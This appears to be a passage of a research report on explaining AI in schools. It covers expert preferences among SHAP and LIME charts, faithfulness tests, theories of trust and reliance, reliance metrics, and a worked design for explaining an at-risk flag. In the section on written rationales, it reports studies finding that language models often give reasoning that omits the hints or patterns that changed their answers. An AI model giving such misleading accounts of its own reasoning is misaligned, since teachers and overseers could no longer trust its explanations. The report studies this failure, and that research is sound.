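Since the methods disagree, one option is to let experts choose between them. Swamy and colleagues interviewed 26 university teachers of science and technology, using the first five interviews as pilots and analysing the other 21. Each of the 21 saw two related courses. Ten saw a programming course taught as a MOOC and as a flipped classroom, where students study the material before class, and 11 saw two MOOCs with different numbers of quizzes. For each course, participants first picked the features they thought best separated passing from failing students. Then they saw three unlabelled charts of feature importance and chose the one they agreed with most. One chart came from LIME and one from SHAP. The researchers made the third, a decoy, by taking a counterfactual explanation and switching features from signs of passing to signs of failing.

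| Course | SHAP | LIME | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, MOOC | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, MOOC | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, MOOC | 0 | 9 | 2 |

These counts follow from the percentages that Swamy and colleagues report. The decoy won 12 of the 42 choices, and random guessing would have given it 14. Only three of the 21 participants chose the same method for both courses. Participants could not have stuck to a method on purpose, because the researchers had hidden the methods' names and shuffled the charts. They were judging the content of each chart, so choosing different methods does not mean they were inconsistent.

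The researchers suspect that people chose whichever chart confirmed what they already believed. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is weak, because the features participants picked beforehand matched their preferred chart only about 26% of the time.

The study is small, and the researchers acknowledge that recruiting through their own contacts biased the sample. But even with a thousand participants, expert approval would be a poor test of whether an explanation matches the model. Teachers know a lot about why students pass, but they don't know what a neural network has computed. If a model relies on an irrelevant feature, such as the ratio of weekend to weekday clicks, a good teacher will think the faithful explanation is wrong and find only a false one convincing. Her approval shows only that an explanation is plausible. Eighteen of the 21 participants came up with at least one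 idea for improving a course, but this isn't evidence of a match either, because people can also get ideas from a false chart.

The alternative is to test explanations against the model. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, for a model that predicts whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly. They removed the features that SHAP ranked highest, retrained the model, and found that it lost more accuracy than when they removed features at random. The rankings were also almost identical across random seeds and different splits of the data. But two simpler ways of ranking features did about as well as SHAP. These results also concern only the ranking for the whole model, which can be right even when the reasons given for Ana are wrong.

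During development, the same test helped Padi and colleagues find a mistake. One feature, the difficulty of the skill, had accidentally been calculated in a way that revealed the answer the model was supposed to predict. SHAP gave that feature 36% of the total importance, and the removal test failed. The explanations helped the developers repair the model before any teacher saw it.

Vinitra Swamy, who led both of the earlier studies, has since moved away from explaining black boxes. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), instead proposes models that are interpretable by design. One of them, InterpretCC, keeps explanations short by limiting how many features it uses for each student. The thesis also reports a study in which 56 teachers evaluated explanations from such models, and interviews with 20 learning scientists about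 inconsistent explanations.

### Why a written rationale is different

SHAP scores, LIME coefficients and counterfactuals all come from running the model on altered inputs, so they are tied at least loosely to its behaviour. A language model's written rationale has no such tie, because the model generates it like any other text. After giving Ana 1 out of 3, the model produces a reason by repeatedly predicting what should come next, given the question, her answer and the mark. The reason is usually one a sensible marker would write, but nothing in this process ensures that it describes how the model computed the mark.

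Developers can have the model write out its reasoning before it gives the mark. The mark then depends partly on that reasoning, because the model uses the text it has already written as input, but the reasoning may leave out other influences. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote reasoning that supported it and almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, reports tests in which researchers added hints to questions. Of the cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both were new models trained to reason at length, and later ones may behave differently.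 In a school, a similar hint might be a teacher's provisional mark or the pupil's previous grade. If a marking tool has access to these, they may raise or lower the mark even though the tool's rationale discusses only the pupil's answer.

The closest test in education is *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), which used transcripts of American primary-school mathematics lessons, cut into 15-minute segments. Expert observers had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Eight small language models, trained on these ratings, scored the segments, and SHAP identified the sentences that had influenced each score most. Nine large language models scored the segments without such training, and the researchers asked them to list the ten most influential sentences. These lists are a restricted kind of rationale, since the models couldn't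 write any prose.

The two sets of ten sentences had an average overlap of only 0.085 (shared sentences divided by distinct sentences across both sets), or between one and two shared sentences per segment. To see which sentences mattered, Bueno and colleagues deleted the ten one by one and had the same model score the segment again. They conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the large models' own lists.

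Their numbers support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. Averaged over the models, each deletion lowered the score by 0.018 points for the small models with SHAP and by 0.017 for the large models with their own lists. The largest effect, 0.039, was for a large model, Qwen3 235B, when its own choices were deleted. Two points favour SHAP. The small models' scores vary less to begin with, so a shift of the same size means more. Deleting SHAP's sentences also affected the large models' scores, but deleting the large models' choices had little effect on the small models' scores. However, a large model's list is supposed to describe only that model, so it can be faithful without describing another one. Nobody computed SHAP scores for the large models, so the low overlap may partly reflect real differences in what the models rely on.

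The scores being explained were also inaccurate. The best small model was off by 0.96 points on average, exactly as much as a program that gives every segment the same middling score. A teacher could therefore learn almost nothing about her feedback from even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a score.

Highlighted words have a similar weakness. *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the words that 20 people with teaching experience highlighted as important when marking short answers with the words to which a scoring model gave the most weight internally. Researchers dispute whether these weights show what influences a model. The overlap was 0.252, against 0.149 for random words. It was almost the same when only the person or only the model had the mark right (0.248) as when both were right or both were wrong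 (0.254). So a teacher who sees the model highlight the words she would have chosen has little reason to think its mark is correct.

### Whether readable models lose accuracy

Because explanations of complex models are this hard to verify, Rudin's advice to use a readable model becomes more attractive, provided that the readable model predicts about as well. It clearly predicted less well in one recent comparison, *What's more important when developing math recommender systems* (Dai, Flanagan and Ogata, 2026), which used 27,431 attempts at mathematics questions by 270 pupils at a Japanese high school. The readable model in that study identifies the concepts a question requires, estimates the pupil's mastery of each from earlier answers, and combines the estimates. The black-box model describes pupils and questions by five unnamed hidden factors, and a hybrid uses hidden factors only to improve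 the mastery estimates.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Readable | 0.639 |
| Hybrid | 0.688–0.692 |
| Black box | 0.772–0.799 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The readable model scores 0.64 and the best black box 0.80. The gap is large, but the readable model was crude. It took its concepts automatically from the wording of the questions and ignored any that a pupil hadn't met before. The best black box also had terms for each pupil's general ability and each question's difficulty. A readable model could include both, which might close part of the gap.

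Padi and colleagues found that different types of model performed almost equally well when given the same information. On two datasets from ASSISTments, an American online tutoring system, a model with named features reached AUCs of 0.697 and 0.717, and neural networks with the same information reached 0.700 and 0.720. Adding signals such as the time since the last practice raised the feature-based model's AUCs to 0.771 and 0.775, even without the time taken on the current question. This suggests that developers gain more from better information than from a more opaque model. But the feature-based model consists of several hundred decision trees, and Padi and colleagues say that nobody could read it directly.

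Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, is a fairer test of whether readable models perform worse. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet et al., 2020) found that logistic regression with well-chosen features beat neural networks on datasets of moderate size, while a neural network did better on very large ones. A single school or district usually has a moderate amount of data, so for predictions about pupils it should ask a vendor to show that a black box does better on similar data. Swamy reports that InterpretCC performs as well as less interpretable networks. Where that holds, there is no trade-off between interpretability and performance.

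But people may not find a readable model easy to understand. When Dai and colleagues showed 12 graduates step-by-step explanations of their three models, the readable one scored lowest for understanding, perhaps because its explanation went through the calculation while the black box's left most of it out. The readable model scored highest on whether the explanations would help with learning mathematics. Twelve people are too few to settle the ranking, but the readable model's explanations could name inequalities and parabolas as the reason a question was hard for a pupil, while the black box's could refer only to "factor 1" and "factor 2".

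## Theories of how an explanation changes trust and reliance

An explanation improves a teacher's decisions only if it changes what she does with the system's advice. Older theories of how this happens come from research on pilots and plant operators, and treat an explanation as information that changes how much people trust a machine. Newer theories treat it as a tool for checking a particular answer, which people use only if the check is possible and worth the effort.

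### Matching trust to the system's ability

People sometimes rely on automation that is failing. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and it ran aground. People also reject automation that works, as some operators in paper mills did. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use these cases to argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust and not for greater trust. They describe three ways in which trust can fit a system's ability:

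- Calibration: the level of trust matches the level of ability. A teacher who expects nine marks in ten to be right is well calibrated if nine in ten are.
- Resolution: trust varies as much as ability does. If a tool is right on 95% of short answers and 60% of essays, a teacher who trusts it almost equally on both has poor resolution.
- Specificity: trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The two LearnLens teachers, for example, trusted its summaries but were wary of its advice.

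A teacher's trust in an AI marking system can be perfectly calibrated even if she doesn't know which three of thirty marks are wrong. To decide whether to accept a single mark, she needs her trust to have resolution and specificity.

Lee and See distinguish information about a system's performance (how well it has worked), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why somebody built it). An explanation of a recommendation is process information. Lee and See expect people to trust a system when they understand its process and that process seems suited to their goals. An explanation should therefore raise a teacher's trust when the reasons look sensible and lower it when they don't. This helps the teacher only if sensible-looking reasons tend to accompany correct recommendations.

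According to Lee and See, people also weigh such information by rules of thumb and feeling, as well as by analysis, and feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. In one experiment they cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A fluent paragraph about Ana's essay could have the same effect on a teacher, whatever its content.

Trust also doesn't fully determine reliance, which depends partly on workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a questionnaire on trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

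### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which *Trust in automated vehicles* describes as a stable trait that varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including how confident the person feels at the time. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the specific system. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust into initial learned trust, which people have before they use the system, and dynamic learned trust, which they form while using it.

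Describing the whole system, say in a training session, would affect initial learned trust, while giving the reasons for Ana's mark would affect dynamic learned trust. Neither changes a teacher's disposition, but the model predicts that the same explanation will work differently on different teachers, and on the same teacher in different situations. A chemistry teacher covering a physics class is less confident in her own judgement than usual, so a plausible reason will probably influence her more. The effect of explanations on trust should also shrink over a term, as the teacher sees for herself when the tool is right. If so, a school can learn little from an hour-long experiment about how explanations affect trust among teachers who have used a tool since September.

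However, people's disposition doesn't reliably predict who will be careless. Lee and See cite a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others noticed 18.7%.

Explanations can also keep learned trust from falling. Kox (2024) found that when a robot deviated from what people expected, their trust dropped if they had little information about what it was doing but held steady if they had more. Steady trust is a good result if the robot had a sound reason for the deviation. But if a marking tool has made a mistake, a teacher whose trust stays the same after reading its explanation has missed a chance to learn from the mistake.

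The two models explain why trust in a system rises and falls, and they include plenty about training and track records. They are much less help to a designer deciding what to put next to a suggested mark so that a teacher will notice when the mark is wrong.

### When checking is worth the effort

One theory is that people over-rely on AI because they tend to think quickly and intuitively, and anchor on the first answer they see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think this makes over-reliance look more inevitable than it is. In their account, people weigh effort against benefits, largely subconsciously, when choosing whether to rely on the AI or engage with the task, either by doing it alone or by checking the AI's answer. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer clearly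 less effort than doing the task.

This would account for many disappointing results. When someone has to answer a question about a passage, checking the AI's reasons takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so being given reasons doesn't make them any more inclined to check the answer. The account predicts that explanations will reduce over-reliance more when the task is hard and when the explanation is easy to follow, and that people will over-rely less when more depends on the answer. Five experiments with mazes supported these predictions.

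Consider a teacher with thirty essays, each of which takes her eight minutes to mark. The AI's suggested mark is wrong on one essay in ten, and she would give up 40 minutes of her evening to prevent one wrong mark. A check that catches every error is then worth 0.1 × 40 = 4 minutes per essay to her. What she does depends on how long the check takes:

| Explanation and stakes | Cost of check (minutes) | Benefit of check (minutes) | Her best choice |
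|---|---|---|---|
| General paragraph that she can check only by marking the essay | 8 | 4 | Accept the mark |
| Quotes the passages that decide the mark | 2 | 4 | Check |
| The same, but the check finds only half the errors | 2 | 2 | Either |
| General paragraph, but a wrong mark matters three times as much | 8 | 12 | Mark the essay herself |

With the quotations, the teacher checks all thirty essays in an hour instead of spending four hours marking them. With the general paragraph, she either accepts every recommendation or marks every essay herself, depending on the stakes, and the explanation doesn't help her in either case.

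This calculation depends on the error rate, but the teacher has only an impression of it, which the explanation may change. If fluent reasons lead her to think that one mark in 25 is wrong, the benefit of checking falls to 1.6 minutes, and she stops making even the two-minute check. So an explanation that is easy to check can increase over-reliance by making the check seem unnecessary. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that trust plays a part but leave it out of their framework. People also tend to look less critically at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). If the teacher and the AI both overrate neat essays, she is least likely to check the marks they both get wrong.

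### What makes an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

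Most explanations are harder to check than the path. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights phrases praising the special effects and the theme. The review does contain this praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to discover this, and by then she no longer needs the highlights.

Faithfulness matters little in this account, at least for a single decision. If the path gets through the maze, it doesn't matter how the AI found it. Likewise, if a rationale correctly points out that Ana's answer is missing units, it doesn't matter whether the AI based its recommendation on that.

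To support the theory, Fok and Weld classify 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five cases, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those three people also achieved it without the explanations. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

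In the teacher's pile of essays, how much she can verify depends on what the AI claims about each one:

- "Uses two sources", with both quoted, takes a few seconds to confirm.
- "Never considers a counter-argument" is harder. She can refute it by finding a counter-argument, but to confirm it she has to read the whole essay.
- "The argument is well sustained" is a judgement with no demonstrably right answer, and experienced examiners may disagree about it.
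- "14 out of 20", with reasons, doesn't show her why the essay shouldn't get 15.

Fok and Weld describe a maze task that resembles the last case. The maze has three exits, and the person has to decide which is nearest. Showing a path to one exit barely helps, because the person still has to find paths to the other two, but Fok and Weld expect that showing paths to all three would help. The equivalent for essay marking would be close to Miller's evaluative AI, perhaps with a sample essay at each mark.

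The theory gives little reason to expect explanations to help teachers judge at-risk flags. Nobody can verify in October that Ana will fail in June, because some of what decides it hasn't happened yet. An explanation can still expose a blunder, such as another pupil's absences in Ana's record. But Fok and Weld point out that an AI is often wrong for credible reasons, so such blunders are rare. They also note that it may be right for bad reasons, so a teacher who dismisses Ana's flag because of the misplaced absences may be dismissing a correct prediction.

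The cost-benefit and verifiability accounts are compatible, and Fok and Weld agree that an explanation can help just by making a check easier. The two accounts differ mainly on motivation. If a school announces that it will audit a sample of marks, the cost-benefit account predicts less over-reliance even if the explanations are useless, because teachers will put more work in. In the verifiability account, the extra work may well improve the marks, but the improvement doesn't come from the explanations.

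A fair objection to the verifiability account is that it treats each decision in isolation. A list of inputs may not help a teacher verify one flag, but after forty flags, the lists may help her notice that the system makes mistakes about pupils who joined mid-year. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people understand a system over time. This understanding could matter more than any single check if a teacher uses the tool every week.

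### Why accuracy can rise while teachers catch fewer errors

Both accounts allow for an explanation that only makes people accept more advice, right and wrong alike. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how often the AI is right. Take a task with two options, such as deciding whether an essay meets a criterion. Let p be the AI's accuracy, u the teacher's rate of under-reliance when the advice is right, and o her rate of over-reliance when it is wrong. Her final accuracy is

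A = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

Now suppose an explanation lowers u by a and raises o by b. She gains a on the cases where the AI is right and loses b on the cases where it is wrong, so her accuracy changes by pa − (1 − p)b. This is positive only if

p > b / (a + b)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the threshold is two-thirds. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy changes by 0.045 − 0.010, a rise of 3.5 percentage points. If it is right 60% of the time, the change is 0.030 − 0.040, a fall of 1 point. For 1,000 judgements, starting from u = 0.15 and o = 0.60, the numbers are:

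| | p = 0.9, no explanation | p = 0.9, explanation | p = 0.6, no explanation | p = 0.6, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 765 | 810 | 510 | 540 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40 | 30 | 160 | 120 |
| Right decisions | 805 | 840 | 670 | 660 |

When the AI is 90% accurate, the explanation adds 35 right decisions, but the teacher catches 30 of the AI's 100 errors, down from 40. If the school employs her to catch errors, the explanation has made her worse at her job. She also introduces 90 errors by rejecting right advice. The pair achieves complementary performance only if she catches more errors than she introduces, which gets harder as the AI's accuracy, p, rises.

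Something like this happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from participants accepting more correct advice. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

The average leaves out more when the AI's errors are concentrated among particular pupils. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 judgements at p = 0.9 concern pupils who are still learning English, and that the AI is right on 60 of those and on 840 of the other 900. With the same explanation, the teacher makes 36 more right decisions about the other pupils and one fewer about the pupils learning English. The school sees a net improvement of 35, but she misses 28 of the AI's 40 errors about the pupils learning English, up from 24.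 Random errors would be spread across the class over a year, whereas these fall disproportionately on the same few pupils.

The formula also weights all mistakes equally. If a school thinks that missing one of the AI's errors is five times as bad as rejecting correct advice, the threshold rises from 67% to 91%, and even the system with 90% accuracy should not include this explanation.

Some interventions instead reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes this effect for cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they go along with the AI. If such a measure lowers o by 0.10 and raises u by 0.05, it improves accuracy only when p is below two-thirds, so it suits a weak system better than a strong one. Explanations can also be timed to the user's trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that supporting reasons work best when trust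 is low, because there is then more under-reliance to remove and over-reliance should rise by less. In the formula, good timing increases a relative to b.

### How to measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people agree with the AI, but it is nearly useless on its own because it counts agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Suppose the AI is right on 24 of 30 yes-or-no judgements, and two teachers each agree with it on 24, an agreement rate of 80%. One agrees with all 24 right answers and rejects all six wrong ones, so she gets all 30 right. The other agrees with 18 right answers and all six wrong ones, and gets 18 right.

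Separating right advice from wrong advice solves that problem but still counts coincidental agreement. When tutors in Chen and colleagues' study could see the AI's label, they gave its wrong answer in 66% of cases, only about 14 points above their baseline of 52%.

One remedy is to ask people for their own answer first, then show the advice and ask again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a measure with two dimensions, which depends on four kinds of case:

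| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect reliance on the AI |

One dimension is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The other is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

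Suppose a teacher makes 100 yes-or-no judgements before seeing an AI's advice. She and the AI are both right on 58 and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on another 20, and she switches to its answer on 12 of these (60%). Only she is right on the remaining 12, and she keeps her answer on nine of these (75%). She never changes her answer when the AI agrees with her, so she ends with 79 right decisions, compared with 70 on her own and 78 for the AI. By the simpler definition, her over-reliance looks very high, because she ends up wrong on 13 of the 22 cases where the AI is wrong. But the AI misled her on only three of those, and she was wrong on the other ten before she saw its advice.

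To test an explanation, a researcher can compare how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, with and without it. If they accept more of the right advice but reject less of the wrong advice, the explanation has persuaded them to accept more advice overall. If they accept more of the right advice and reject at least as much of the wrong advice, the explanation has helped them tell the two apart, or at least done no harm.

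The method has drawbacks. People who have just committed themselves to an answer may defend it, and a teacher who marks every essay before she sees the AI's mark saves no time, so the experiment doesn't resemble normal use. It also discards most of the data, so the figure of 75% rests on 12 judgements out of 100. The alternative is to compare people who receive advice with a separate group who work without it, which is more natural but can't show whose mind the advice changed.

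Researchers also define "appropriate reliance" in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three definitions and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. If someone starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and ends up with the right answer, one definition counts this as appropriate reliance, another counts it as "beneficial under-reliance", and Schemmer and colleagues' measure leaves it out. Two experiments that both report "appropriate reliance" may therefore not be comparable.

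Judging reliance by outcomes is also a problem when the AI makes predictions about pupils. If the system flags two pupils with identical records and only one goes on to fail, accepting the flag was appropriate for that pupil and inappropriate for the other, although no teacher could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when people follow the AI in cases where they should expect it to do better than they would. This is fairer to the teacher, but if all she knows is that she is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, by this standard she should accept every flag, and she will never catch an error.

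## How to get from a theory to an explanation a teacher can use

Developers can choose an explanation because software for it exists, because users ask for it, or because a theory predicts that it will improve a decision. Miller (2017) writes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most research on explainable AI has relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thinks the people who understand the models best are badly placed to judge which explanations will help everyone else.

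*EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, argues that working directly from users' stated requirements may not suit explainable AI. A teacher who has never seen a counterfactual explanation is unlikely to ask for one. Some questions also have only one sensible answer, so asking them doesn't help a designer decide what to put on the screen. In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven teachers in China whether they would want to know why an AI platform had produced its results, and all seven said yes.

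A theory gives a reason why a particular piece of information should change a particular decision, and an experiment can then test whether it does. A theory can also show that two explanations are the same. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* that some explanations only present the same information in another form. If a teacher needs to know how often flags are right, turning a list of SHAP scores into a bar chart won't help her.

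### Supporting good reasoning and countering errors

Wang and colleagues built their framework from research in philosophy, psychology and medical decision-making. It has four parts: how people should reason, how they actually reason, how AI systems generate explanations, and how those explanations can support good reasoning or counter errors.

Their main model of good reasoning is one that doctors learn. You notice a problem, form a hypothesis, work out what else should be true if the hypothesis is right, and look for observations that would refute it. A teacher who sees Ana's physics marks fall might suspect that she hasn't understood forces. If so, her homework on forces should also be poor, and if it isn't, the teacher needs another hypothesis. Good decisions also take into account how likely each outcome is and how much it matters.

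People often use mental shortcuts, especially when they are tired or short of time. Research cited by Wang and colleagues found that expert doctors tended to reason from the findings to a diagnosis, while novices tended to start with a diagnosis and look for findings that matched it, which led to more errors. A screen that opens with "high risk" may lead even an experienced teacher to start with that conclusion and look for evidence that fits it.

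The framework matches four common biases with features of an explanation that might counter them. Its original examples are medical, so the school examples are this report's own.

| Bias | How it might affect a teacher | What the explanation could include |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Ana resembles a pupil who failed last year, so she must be about to fail | Typical pupils for each outcome, with their similarities to Ana and differences from her |
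| Availability | One memorable failure makes failing seem common | How many pupils fail overall |
| Anchoring | The teacher fixes on the system's verdict and stops considering others | Evidence for several outcomes, and what would change the prediction |
| Confirmation | She notices only what fits the flag | The evidence before the prediction, and how many pupils fail overall |

Wang and colleagues would also show the system's inputs and the uncertainty in its output, to keep trust at the right level. Their advice to put the evidence first contradicts the usual practice of opening with a simple verdict and showing the details only to people who click.

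They tried out the framework with 14 hospital doctors, using a tool that predicted intensive-care patients' diagnoses from their vital signs. Each doctor diagnosed one or two real cases in a session of about half an hour. Most chose to form their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's. One doctor saw the system get his first case right, started from its predictions on his second, and got that case wrong. This fits the theory, but one doctor's experience is weak evidence for it.

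The sessions also revealed needs the designers hadn't anticipated. Doctors wanted to see raw data such as heart traces, even if the model hadn't used them. They also wanted to know how common a diagnosis was among similar patients, which they found more useful than the rate among all patients. One doctor was puzzled that one blood pressure reading counted for a heart attack and another against it, and doctors preferred to see related factors together. The study shows how doctors used the explanations, but without a comparison group it can't show whether they diagnosed better. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework doesn't cover accountability or explanation as a conversation.

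### What people expect from an explanation

Miller starts from how people explain things to each other. He surveyed over 250 publications and concluded that explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

Explanations are contrastive because people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. It is a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. A teacher who asks why the system flagged Ana could have at least three foils in mind:

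- Why is Ana at high risk and not at low risk?
- Why did the system flag Ana and not Ben, who has the same grades?
- Why did it flag her this month and not in September?

The answer to the second question might be missed homework, and the answer to the third might be a bad test. The foil for SHAP scores is roughly the average pupil, and a teacher who has taught Ana since September is probably not asking how Ana differs from the average pupil.

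Explanations are selected because people expect one or two causes rather than the whole list. They are social because the explainer takes account of what the listener already believes. For example, a form tutor who takes the register every morning doesn't need to be told that Ana is often absent.

Miller adds that people find statistical relationships less satisfying than causes, which is a problem for at-risk flags because they rest on correlations. Wang and colleagues' advice to show how many pupils fail can still hold, because it is meant to improve decisions, while Miller is describing what people accept as an explanation. A teacher may find "five in eight flagged pupils pass" useless for explaining Ana's case and still need it to decide what to do.

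Miller's findings are therefore a good guide to the form of an explanation, but an explanation can follow them and still be persuasive and wrong. He notes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get people to act. Such an explanation would be worse for a teacher who is trying to work out whether a flag is wrong.

### What education adds

Khosravi and colleagues adapt general advice on explainable AI to education in a framework called XAI-ED. It has six dimensions, each of which amounts to a question for the designer:

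- Stakeholders: who needs the explanation? Ana's physics teacher and her parents would need different ones.
- Benefits: what should it help them do? Possible benefits include better conversations between teachers and pupils, and holding the school to account.
- Approaches: should it describe one prediction or the whole model, and should it use scores, examples or counterfactuals?
- Models: would a simpler model that is easier to explain predict as well?
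- Designs: who shapes the explanation, and how much say do theory and users each have?
- Pitfalls: how could it mislead people or encourage bad behaviour? A pupil who learns that opening quizzes lowers her risk score can open them without reading them.

XAI-ED is a useful checklist, but it doesn't predict which explanation will work. Khosravi and colleagues describe theory-driven design as one option, yet all four of their case studies used co-design or user-centred design. They also list incomplete explanations as a pitfall, because these give people a false sense of understanding. But Miller found that people want only one or two causes. A short explanation with a warning about what it leaves out, which Khosravi and colleagues suggest, would partly address both points.

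Theories of teaching are more specific about content. Professional vision is a teacher's ability to notice what matters in a classroom and interpret it. van Leeuwen, Strauß and Rummel (2023), in *Participatory design of teacher dashboards*, apply the idea to screens that show teachers what pupils are doing. They distinguish diagnostic cues, which are related to learning, from non-diagnostic ones. In group work, the quality of what a pupil says is diagnostic, but the amount is not. A dashboard that counts contributions may therefore send the teacher to a quiet pupil who is doing fine.

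Teachers who notice the right cue can still interpret it in opposite ways. In an earlier study by van Leeuwen and others, a dashboard showed whether groups were agreeing or debating. Some teachers took agreement as a good sign because the atmosphere was friendly. Others valued debate, which research has linked to learning. "Mirroring" dashboards only display cues, while "advising" dashboards also suggest how to interpret them. An advising dashboard could have settled that disagreement, but its suggestion could also be wrong, so teachers would have to check that too.

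Theories of self-regulated learning describe how pupils plan their work, monitor it and reflect on it afterwards. Chen (2025), in *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, built a dashboard for university students around these phases. An explanation based on these theories would help a teacher distinguish a pupil who never plans her revision from one who plans it but doesn't notice that she has misunderstood the topic. But the data this requires is hard to get. Khosravi and colleagues cite a review in which no study of dashboards had data on the tactics and strategies that learners used. If a system tells a teacher that a pupil plans badly, that is probably a guess based on the pupil's clicks.

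Assessment should also match what the class has been taught. Six of the seven teachers Wei and colleagues interviewed said they checked for this, and one said they don't attribute poor results to the pupils when questions go beyond the current material. The system Wei and colleagues then built approximates this check by comparing a question's difficulty with the class's ability. This is a weak substitute, since a class can find a topic hard even after weeks of lessons on it. It would be better to ask the teacher, who knows what the class has been taught.

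### An explanation for a flagged pupil

Suppose an early-warning system flags Ana in November as likely to fail her summer physics exam. As in Kieser and colleagues' hypothetical system, three in eight flagged pupils fail, compared with one in 20 of all pupils. A plain feature-importance explanation might look like this:

| Ana: high risk (38%) | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average risk | 5 |
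| Homework not handed in | +14 |
| Last test score | +11 |
| Absences | +6 |
| Quiz attempts | +4 |
| Last year's grade | −2 |

Designing an alternative starts with the teacher's decision. She has to decide this week whether to do anything about Ana and, if so, whether to go over a topic again, talk to Ana, or ask a colleague who looks after pupils' welfare. The table gives her little help in choosing.

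The next step is to consider what the teacher knows that isn't in the model's data. She knows whether she taught the topic before the test, and whether Ana has been handing in homework on paper. She may know that Ana's parents have just separated. The model has the records of hundreds of earlier pupils, more than she can remember.

The theory to try is confirmation bias. If the teacher sees "high risk" first, she will tend to interpret everything else as support for it and may not ask whether the test was fair. So one requirement is that she can form her own view of what is wrong, and check it against something concrete, before she sees the prediction.

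If the screen shows only flagged pupils, seeing Ana's name there reveals the prediction. The list therefore has to include some unflagged pupils, preferably the ones the system is least sure about. A teacher with 150 pupils would have about 12 flags. Adding eight other pupils at two minutes each would take her another 16 minutes, though she might also spot someone the system has missed.

For the content, Miller's account suggests choosing a foil and one or two differences. The teacher has known Ana since September, so the natural question is what has changed. Professional vision suggests showing where Ana lost her marks, because a total doesn't reveal what she has failed to understand. The explanation could read:

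> Ana, physics, since half-term
>
> Ana handed in all six homework tasks before half-term and one of the five since. Her test score fell from 14 to 8 out of 20. Of the 12 marks she lost, nine were on questions 6 to 9, where pupils have to rearrange an equation.
>
> You may know things that aren't in the system's data. Had the class practised rearranging equations before the test? Has Ana handed in any homework on paper? Has anything changed for her since half-term?
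>
> What do you think is going on? (The rest appears once you have answered.)
>
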